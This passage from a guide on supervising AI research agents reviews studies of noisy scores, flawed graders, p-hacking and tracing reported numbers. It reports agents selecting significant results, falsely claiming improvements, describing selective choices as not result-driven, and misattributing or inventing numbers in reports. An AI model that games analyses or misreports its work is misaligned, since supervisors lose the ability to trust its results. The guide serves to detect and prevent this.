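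Scores vary especially widely on small test sets. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests without retraining them. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On that test, the gains from several recent training methods for small models fell within the starting model's variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small. Changing the hardware alone moved one model's score by up to 8 points, which is another reason to run the baseline and the new method on the same machines.

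### When small gains are noise and large ones are shortcuts

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on a much larger scale. They studied agent evolution, in which an AI system repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, memory or supporting code and usually keeps the versions that score higher. They tested seven such methods with up to six models on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 independent runs, and scored each result 8 or 16 times.

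Most differences between methods were small compared with the noise. For 217 of 341 pairs of methods, the difference in average score was less than one standard deviation of the difference between single runs. In nine papers on agent evolution, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of those results included an estimate of variation, and only 6 of 171 were averaged over more than one run.

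Zeng and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how many runs would confirm a 3.4-point lead. The number ranged from 5 per method on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, to 23 on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line. On Terminal-Bench, choosing the best of four methods from one run of each would be right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

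Results vary partly because evolution produces a different agent each time, and partly because the same agent gets different scores on different attempts. The scoring noise is easy to reduce. Scoring each finished agent many times would cut the number of evolution runs needed on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about 3. A supervisor should therefore find out which source of noise is larger before running more training.

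The same noise can mislead an agent while it searches. Zeng and colleagues carefully re-scored every version from 16 evolution runs on Terminal-Bench. The scores recorded during the search had risen by about 7 to 9 points, but the re-scored change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. At each step, the system had kept versions that scored well only by luck.

Gains of 10 to 40 points are too large to be noise, but many of them turned out to come from flaws in the evaluation. On twelve benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues looked for the one instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the single sentence recovered a median of 90% of it. They then repaired the flawed evaluations and scored the same agents again, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points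 to 0.8. The table shows four benchmarks for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Benchmark | Flaw in the evaluation | Baseline before and after repair | Gain before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | The grader treated every formula as an empty cell | 35.3 → 69.4 | 38.4 → 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | The grader accepted only a bare whole number | 11.5 → 80.3 | 39.5 → 2.5 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | The prompt left out the official instruction to give only the value | 35.5 → 61.0 | 21.1 → −0.1 |
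| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | The grader rejected correct answers in different words | 51.2 → 83.8 | 6.7 → 5.5 |

These errors were in the baselines as much as in the new methods. The original agent could already solve most of the mathematics problems, but the grader couldn't parse its answers. A supervisor who sees a gain of 30 points should read twenty of the baseline answers marked wrong before she reads about the new method.

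Large gains are sometimes real. On HotpotQA, most of this model's gain remained after the repair because the evolved agent had become better at finding information. Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in four of the twelve benchmarks. They chose each sentence after inspecting the evolved agents, so the test shows that one sentence was enough but doesn't rule out that evolution had found something else. The study covers only agents whose underlying model stays fixed, so its figures may not apply to experiments that train a model.

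### Improvements that agents claim during a run

An agent's judgement of its own intermediate results matters because the agent uses it to choose the next experiment. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined these judgements in the records of 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. Six tasks involved further training of a small language model, five involved chip design, and one was the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to beat a record for training speed. An AI model extracted the agent's conclusion from each experiment, with supporting quotations, and a program checked that every quotation appeared in the record.

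Only 16 of the runs, on the speedrun and chip design, had logs that allowed Shi and colleagues to test these conclusions. They counted an experiment as truly improved if its logged result beat the best result so far in the same run. There were 310 such experiments with logged results from the speedrun and 150 from chip design:

| Agent's conclusion | Truly improved: speedrun | Truly improved: chip design | Built on later: speedrun | Built on later: chip design |
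|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No conclusion stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, results the agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than other results were. But most of these claims were still wrong, and the agents built on 91% of them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 extended an improvement that was not real. Shi and colleagues attribute the false claims to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changed the loss more than most changes to the configuration did. In chip design, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result on which the agent had stated no conclusion.

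Under Shi and colleagues' strict definition, a claimed improvement would count as false if any earlier version had done better, even if the agent only meant that the change improved on the previous version. The logged results are also noisy, so a few of the "true" improvements may have been due to chance. Sixteen runs on two kinds of task are too few to estimate how often agents make false claims in general.

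A supervisor can still interrupt this pattern with little effort. She can have the agent run the unchanged baseline several times at the start, as the strongest human experts in TasteVal did, and log the spread of the results. If a later result beats the current best by a margin small enough for that spread to explain, the agent has to rerun both versions with new seeds before it builds on the change.

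## Counting everything that was tried

A supervisor can't judge how surprising a gain is unless she knows how many attempts the agent made to get it. A gain of 1.5 points from a single planned comparison may be worth following up, but the best of twenty attempts can easily show the same gain even when none of them works. An agent that p-hacks reports only the favourable attempts, which hides how many it made.

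The name p-hacking comes from the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A single test of a method that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of a false success.

People p-hacked long before agents did. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which became famous for findings such as larger plates making people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often reanalysed its data until something significant appeared, and 18 of its papers were retracted. The reanalysis took years of staff time, whereas in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 statistical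 models to a dataset and picked one to report in about 15 minutes, for $1.68.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose an agent tests twenty ideas that have no real effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is 64%.

The same applies to scores. Suppose the agent makes twenty runs that differ only by chance, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest of twenty values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run will look about 1.5 points better than average.

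| Attempts | Chance of at least one false success | Expected lead of the best run over the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.0 |

In the blur experiment the spread is only about 0.28 points, but the best of twenty baseline runs would still beat the average by about 0.5, which is enough to reach the threshold in the brief without any blurring.

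Real attempts are rarely independent. Twenty ways of analysing the same data tend to give similar results, so the chance of at least one false success is usually lower than 64%, though still well above 5%.

### How an agent p-hacks without intending to

An agent can p-hack without intending to deceive, by stopping when a result looks good. Suppose it adds seeds in batches, tests the difference after each batch and stops at the first significant result. With up to ten equal batches, a method that has no effect will produce a significant result about 19% of the time.

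Leaving out runs has a similar effect. If the agent dropped the seed 2 pair from the blur experiment as unreliable because that run had crashed once, the gain would rise from 0.8 to 0.95 points. The agent may also change the question midway. If overall accuracy doesn't improve, it can look at the ten animals separately, and the chance that at least one shows a significant change is about 40% even if blurring does nothing. Each of these decisions can sound reasonable in a log, but the agent makes them after seeing the scores and probably wouldn't have made them if the scores had been better.

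Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, such as earnings and health after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The agents could explore the data freely, and the prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". An honest test would be significant about 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results far more often:

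| Agent's model | Simulated trials with a significant reported result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The statistical programs the agents wrote were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran such programs on thousands of new datasets that contained no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time. The false findings came from the choice of which analysis to report. The prompt put some pressure on the agents by asking for something compelling, but it also told them to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

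An agent's description of its own conduct is poor evidence of whether it selected which results to emphasize. In another experiment, GPT-6-Luna fitted the same statistical model to six survey questions about welfare. It wrote in its log that looking at the other questions was "not a result-driven decision", then led with the question that had "the clearest negative estimate".

Machine-learning projects give agents the same opportunity. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that their models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. When real progress is that small, a lucky run can easily look like the best idea, and these agents submitted the best of many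 near-identical runs with little disclosure. The evaluation has covered only one technique so far.

The person giving the instructions may also want a positive result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. One experimenter asked the agent whether any seven-day period had a significant result; a four-week test contains 22 such periods. Another asked for valid reasons to remove a particular date, because the result would be significant without it. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions, so it shows that the problem occurs in ordinary use but not how common it is.

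### When the request favours an answer

Several recent studies test whether an agent's conclusions follow the wishes or beliefs in its prompt. Three of them use the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The question is a useful test because 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams made different but defensible choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving.

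Miao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 personas with opposing beliefs on this question and three others, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria. They asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and never for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its finding. Agents with pro-immigration personas tended to report positive effects, and those with anti-immigration personas negative ones. The gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

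According to the logs, the two groups of agents had almost the same average results in the first round, and the gap arose as they decided what to try next. When a simple model gave a negative estimate, an agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence, while an agent with the pro-immigration persona attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The final choice of one model out of a hundred widened the gap further.

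An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The human experts often disagreed with one another, so the second figure is rough. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as in a published paper. Like a supervisor who reads only the final report, they had no way to know the results of the other 99 models.

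In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), stating a belief had little effect. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each analysed the immigration question 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the agent as a researcher who believed that immigration reduces support, and one told the agent to select the results that agreed most closely with that hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported:

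| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Request to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed under the request to confirm. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain. But the agent did change how it drew conclusions from its estimates. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a decision rule from its plan, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Under the request to confirm, only two of the 20 did.

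Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the new verdicts mainly to plans that left out a rule. That is probably only part of the explanation, because at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis. A written rule is not enough if the agent itself decides whether the result meets it. For the blur experiment, the supervisor can instead have a short program compare the average gain with 0.5 points and print the verdict.

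A larger study also found that what an agent is asked to do affects its results more than what it is told to believe. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four older models 4,946 times on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Telling the agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question, between agents told that it was implausible and agents openly encouraged to p-hack.

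In that study, an AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation, compared with about 22% of the others. The rejections narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The transcripts probably helped, because an auditor can see a search in a transcript that it could not see in a report.

The studies disagree about personas partly because they used different models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the original prompts. Sonnet 4.6 behaved as before, with 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration persona reporting significant negative effects and 9 of 19 with the pro-immigration persona reporting significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

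The design of the experiments also affects how much selection they can reveal. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one model out of a hundred, which left the most room for selection. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so their results can't show which one an agent would have reported as its main result.

Newer models may therefore still report results selectively even when personas don't influence them. Personas did not sway GPT-6-Luna, but the same model reported significant results in 98% of the trials where there was no effect. A supervisor should avoid asking an agent to find evidence that blurring helps, or to lead with its most compelling result. She can instead ask whether blurring changes accuracy by at least 0.5 points, and say that a negative answer is equally useful.

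### A ledger and a plan that the agent can't edit

The most basic remedy is the ledger that the brief asks for, which logs every run. The harness, the software that runs the agent and starts its experiments, should write the ledger because agents keep records unreliably. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues found that 128 of 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan, training logs for each seed or a record of attempted work.

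The supervisor can then compare the ledger with the report. Suppose the report on the blur experiment describes ten runs, but the ledger lists 34, nine more than the brief allowed. If the extra nine all used blurring and started just after a first comparison showed a gain of 0.3 points, she knows the agent kept trying until the result improved.

A count of runs can still be too low, because an agent can compare fifty subgroups inside one script and the harness will record a single run. A safer method is to have the scoring program add an entry to the ledger each time it calculates a score, and to let no other program read the labels. Even a complete ledger leaves out the tests that an agent would have made if the data had looked different. If an agent notices in a chart that blurring seems to help with wolves and then tests only wolves, the ledger shows one test, although a similar pattern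 in any of the other nine animals could have led it to test that animal instead.

A plan fixed in advance deals with that problem. A full preregistration goes further than the research brief by also fixing the exclusions and the analysis, and researchers store it where they can't change it unnoticed. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the protection depends on the data not existing yet. If an agent already has the data, it can try fifty analyses in an hour and then write a plan for the best one. So the supervisor should save the plan before the agent receives the data, or at least before anyone calculates a test score.

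Counting every attempt is harder when a language model produces the measurements, for example by grading answers, because the model can always be rerun. An agent can reword the grading prompt until the new method wins. Thomas and colleagues propose writing down the prompt, the settings, the analysis and the rules for which future models are eligible, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

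The test used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model had to identify which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, though presumably none were. In the other, it had to judge which of two days of eating had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, about 73% of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven configurations failed to carry over.

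The 73% is partly due to a low threshold. In the calorie task, a configuration counted as a false effect if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons, and pure guessing would reach that about 31% of the time. Some configurations probably met the threshold by chance and then missed it when retested. The supervisor benefits either way, but more than a quarter of the false effects remained, and she has to wait for a new model.

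A plan can also leave an agent free to explore. At Meta, Daley and colleagues let people look anywhere when they debug an experiment, but say the decision to launch a product should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration set before the test began. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and tests that someone extended after seeing the results. The agent chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every number it reports.

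### Correcting for the count, or confirming once

A supervisor who knows how many tests were run can require stronger evidence from each. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/19 to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

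Agents sometimes apply such corrections unprompted, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on them to. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected the p-values of nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the finding, and at most a quarter of the reports on significant findings gave it in the opening.

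The number of tests also depends on the data the agent sees. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol analyse data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agent counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random parts of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. A correction based on this count can be too lenient, because it omits tests the agent would have run on other data. It can also be so strict that real effects no longer count as significant.

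Testing the final method on untouched data removes the need to count what was tried. The agent searches as widely as it likes on the training and validation data, then freezes one method. The supervisor tests that method once, with new seeds and data not used in the search. If the agent picked the winner from twenty useless ideas, the winner's expected lead drops from 1.5 points to zero, and the chance of a false success is 5% again, however many ideas the agent tried. Gunsilius and colleagues ran agents' programs on new datasets and found a low rate of false findings, which shows the same effect.

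The confirmation requires her to hold back data, and if she reserves half of a small dataset, the smallest effect she can reliably detect in either half grows by about 40%. She also gets only one try, because if she lets the agent send a second and a third candidate to the same kind of test after the first fails, the chance of at least one false success rises to 14%. The reusable holdout allows more tries but gives noisier answers. For most machine-learning experiments, where test data are plentiful, a single confirmation probably gives the most protection for the effort of any of these remedies.

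### Showing every defensible analysis

Sometimes no fresh data exist, as with a historical survey or a finished trial. The supervisor can then have agents run many defensible analyses and show all the results, usually in a chart sorted from lowest to highest estimate. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. For the blur experiment, it could cover three networks, three lengths of blurring and two metrics, with all 18 gains in one table.

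Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question, at a cost of about $100, using agents with positive, negative and neutral personas. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed the checks, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95% confidence interval. So for this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did, and a p-value covers only sampling uncertainty.

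They also propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternative analyses. It is twice the share of analyses whose estimates are at least as extreme in the same direction. If 1% of the analyses gave an estimate at least as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.02. Among the results that human teams reported on this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from the agents' collection. That suggests selective reporting, but human teams may also have had good reasons to prefer methods that agents rarely try.

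The m-value depends on who generates the alternatives. Adding agents with an extreme persona would widen the range and make an extreme result look ordinary. The m-value also doesn't show whether the agent chose an analysis because of its result. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's welfare finding. Yet the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the data favoured it as it was overall.

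A multiverse can also show where a brief is too vague. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the referee study and let them make the choices it left open. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices mattered little in that case. If the estimates had varied widely, the method would have needed more detail.

### Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

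Gunsilius and colleagues arrived at the figure of 2.4 through selective replay, a method that measures how strongly an agent's choice depends on the results and corrects the p-value accordingly. It takes advantage of the fact that someone can reset an agent and run it again on different data, which is impossible with a human analyst. The steps are:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, chooses an analysis and reports a p-value, p.
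2. A program draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the data each, without using any record twice in the same subsample.
3. The program runs the agent's original analysis on each subsample. It labels the subsample favourable if the new p-value is at or below p, and unfavourable otherwise.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses each subsample from the beginning. It commits to an analysis before it sees the original one, and then states whether the two are the same.
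5. The program calculates how often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples (a₁) and on unfavourable ones (a₀).

The corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

When there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share p of all datasets is favourable. The top of the fraction is the probability that a dataset is favourable and the agent chooses this analysis, and the bottom is the probability that the agent chooses it at all. The result is the probability that a dataset is favourable, given that the agent would have reported this analysis on it. The corrected p-value equals the original if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable data, and it equals 1 if the agent never chooses the analysis on unfavourable data.

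In the restaurant study, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. The copies chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer counts as significant. The welfare finding remained significant, though its p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030.

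Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on cases where they knew the correct answer. For the placebo row, they used data from three published studies and gave participants meaningless treatment labels.

| Data | Agent's result significant | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real data, placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
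| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removes nearly all of the false findings, but also some real ones. A preplanned test of employment would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0%. With an open-ended prompt, the copies may never choose the original analysis again, in which case the method gives no estimate and treats the result as not significant. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect.

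Selective replay rests on several assumptions:

- The supervisor wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not steer the agent during the work.
- The model, tools and settings are the same in every replay.
- The records are independent of one another, or fall into independent groups that the program keeps whole. Time series don't qualify.
- The original analysis would give a valid p-value if someone had planned it in advance.
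- The agent's code is correct, and the agent describes its analysis truthfully.
- The agent is about as selective on a small subsample as on the full data, and chooses the original analysis often enough to measure.

The method assumes that the code is correct and the reports are truthful, which is a large assumption because agents' reports often differ from their code. It corrects only for selection, so the supervisor has to check the code and the reports separately.

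Selective replay also has to be repeated many times. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 replays for each simulated trial and 3,000 for the restaurant study. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, those would cost roughly $400 to $5,000. Replaying a machine-learning project also means repeating its training runs. An average Opus 5.5 attempt in TasteVal cost $282, and at that price 240 replays would cost about $68,000. Training on a tenth of the photographs could also change whether blurring helps. Selective replay therefore suits statistical analyses of data that nobody can collect again, but a supervisor who can still get new test photographs will learn more from one planned confirmation.

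## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

An agent can run a sound experiment and then copy the wrong number into its report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown* and searched by hand for the source of each one. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave the same value for the quantity the paper described. The remaining 53 were unsupported, although 47 of them appeared in the agents' files as values for a different experiment, metric or run.

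The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. The annotators found nothing in the files to support the last six numbers. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents had apparently calculated others while writing without saving them, so the files alone could not show that any of the six was fabricated.

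The misattributed numbers had several causes:

| Mistake | What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | One of the seeds |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | A version that the control was meant to be compared with |
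| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | A log line saying that one step took 1.57 seconds |

A misattributed number is usually easier to correct than a fabricated one, because the right value may be a few lines away in the same file. Until it is corrected, though, it can do just as much harm. If an agent reports the baseline's score as the new method's, the comparison is invalid even though both numbers are real.

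Reading the report more closely rarely shows whether its numbers came from a real run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) prints two made-up tables of scores for text classifiers and asks the reader to pick the real one.

### Why searching the files fails

An automatic search of the agent's files for each reported number can catch a number that no run produced, but it misses a misattributed number because that number is in the files. If the agent reported seed 3's accuracy of 92.4% as the average accuracy with blurring, the search would find 92.4 in the results for seed 3 and the number would pass the check.

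Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched result files for values matching the reported numbers in two samples. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, because result files contain so many values that even a wrong number usually matches one. When the researchers slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

### How the checker works

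Their own checker also asks whether the matching entry describes the same thing as the sentence or table in the paper. It is an ordinary program that uses no AI model, and it works in six steps:

1. It extracts each claim from the paper's source. A claim is a number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. The program also saves the context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
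2. It indexes the numbers in the result files, along with their labels. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside long lists of raw data.
3. It matches values at the reported precision. A saved accuracy of 0.9203 matches a reported 92.0%, for example, because it rounds to that figure.
4. It scores how well the words in each matching entry's label overlap with the words in the claim's context, and keeps the best score.
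5. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. It returns one of three verdicts. The claim is *certified* if its score reaches 0.12 and beats every decoy's. It is *untraced* if no suitable entry has the value, and *unattributed* if the value is there but no entry passes both tests.

If C is the set of content words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's label, the score in step 4 is

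|C ∩ E| / √( |C ∪ E| × |C| ).

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels, which would overlap with almost any sentence. Suppose the context of the 92.0% in the blur report has 12 content words. An entry whose label shares four of its five words with that context scores 4 / √(13 × 12), or 0.32. An entry whose label shares only one of its four words scores 0.07, which is below the threshold.

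The decoys protect against coincidental matches. If a decoy, a value that nobody reported, fits the sentence as well as the reported value does, the reported value's fit is weak evidence that it belongs there.

Two claims from the study show how the checker differs from a simple search. One paper reported that a measure of entropy in a quantum system rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one had the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a network that compresses its input. That value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

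### What the checker catches and misses

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the checker's threshold before they labelled any claims. On papers they held out for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

However, the checker certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper, and most of the others are traceable too (an estimated 57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample). The checker missed some of these because the sentence reported several results at once, which diluted the overlap. In other cases, a different entry scored higher than the correct one, or a decoy fitted equally well. A decoy could easily fit equally well in the blur experiment, where one decoy for the average of 92.0 is 92.4, the score for seed 3, and the two entries probably have very similar labels.

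The overlap score also gives every word equal weight. Suppose the agent puts a validation score in the column for test scores. The label "blur first validation accuracy" might share three of its four words with the context, which would give a score of 0.24, twice the threshold. If no decoy fitted as well, the checker would certify the wrong number. The checker also ignores whole numbers, so it can't detect when a paper reports ten seeds but the agent ran nine.

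The estimates are somewhat uncertain. Two of the study's authors labelled the numbers. They didn't see the checker's verdicts, but they saw the three entries it ranked highest, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

### Using an AI verifier as well

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same context and the same three entries to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to label each number. The table compares the methods on all 211 numbers:

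| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 100% | 94% (50 of 53) |
| AI verifier | 95% | 36% (19 of 53) |
| Checker | 49% | 13% (7 of 53) |

The AI verifier recognised nearly every traceable number, but it accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker did. All 19 that it wrongly accepted were misattributed, which is the kind of error the check is meant to find.

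The checker and the AI verifier work better together. Of the numbers not used in tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. When the AI verifier accepted a number the checker had not certified, it was right about 80% of the time. A supervisor can therefore accept the numbers that pass both checks and use the AI verifier's opinion to decide which of the others a person should look at first.

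The checker's results also differed widely between agents. In the 99 papers where it found claims and finished the check, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 17% from each of the other seven agents. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of numbers that can be traced, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers.

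Claude Opus 5.5 scored well with the benchmark's AI grader, but the checker certified just 14% of the model's numbers. The grader applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper. Opus 5.5 may therefore have reported its headline results correctly and the rest less reliably, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues would need more hand-labelled papers to confirm this. A supervisor who spot-checks only the abstract could miss errors in the other results.

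### Generating the tables from result files

Recording which run produced a number is easier than working it out later. The harness can give each run an identifier at the start and save all of that run's results under the identifier. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific papers with AI, lists what a reported number should be traceable to: the code version, a fingerprint of the data, the seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A program then builds the tables from the result files, and the agent writes only the text around them.

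A claim ledger can record where each number comes from. For the blur experiment, with A for the baseline runs and B for the blurred ones, it might contain:

| Number in the report | Source | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 91.2% | Test accuracy, runs A1 to A5 | Mean |
| 92.0% | Test accuracy, runs B1 to B5 | Mean |
| 0.8 points | The two means above | Difference |

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems, has a ledger that links each numerical claim to a file and a location within it. A program confirmed that rebuilding the tables from the frozen results reproduces every one byte for byte. A supervisor can run the same test in seconds, and it would reveal any table entry the agent had edited by hand.

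Averages need a separate check, because an agent can report one seed's score as the mean. The system in *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) accepts an average only if it can recalculate that average from the individual runs. Other derived numbers, such as a gain of 0.8 points, need a recorded formula. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) already had agents write such formulas, and linked the numbers in the results section to the output file and lines of code they came from.

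*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, which keeps a registry of every value that the runs produced. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it, and tables come straight from it. Another program then checks each number in the text against the values for the same experimental condition, and rejects the whole paper if a number in the abstract or results has no match. Without this verification, an automatic review accepted five papers out of ten instead of three, but three of the five contained values that were in no record. Ten topics are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that invented numbers can make a paper look better to an automatic reviewer.

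### Who chooses the numbers

Even when a program fills in a table correctly, the report can be misleading if the agent chooses which results go into the table. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in papers by AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system. One paper reported a score of 25.39, but the solution the system had selected scored 22.79. The reported score came from a side experiment in which the system had removed part of its method to see what that part contributed. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of all the experiments and took the score from the wrong one.

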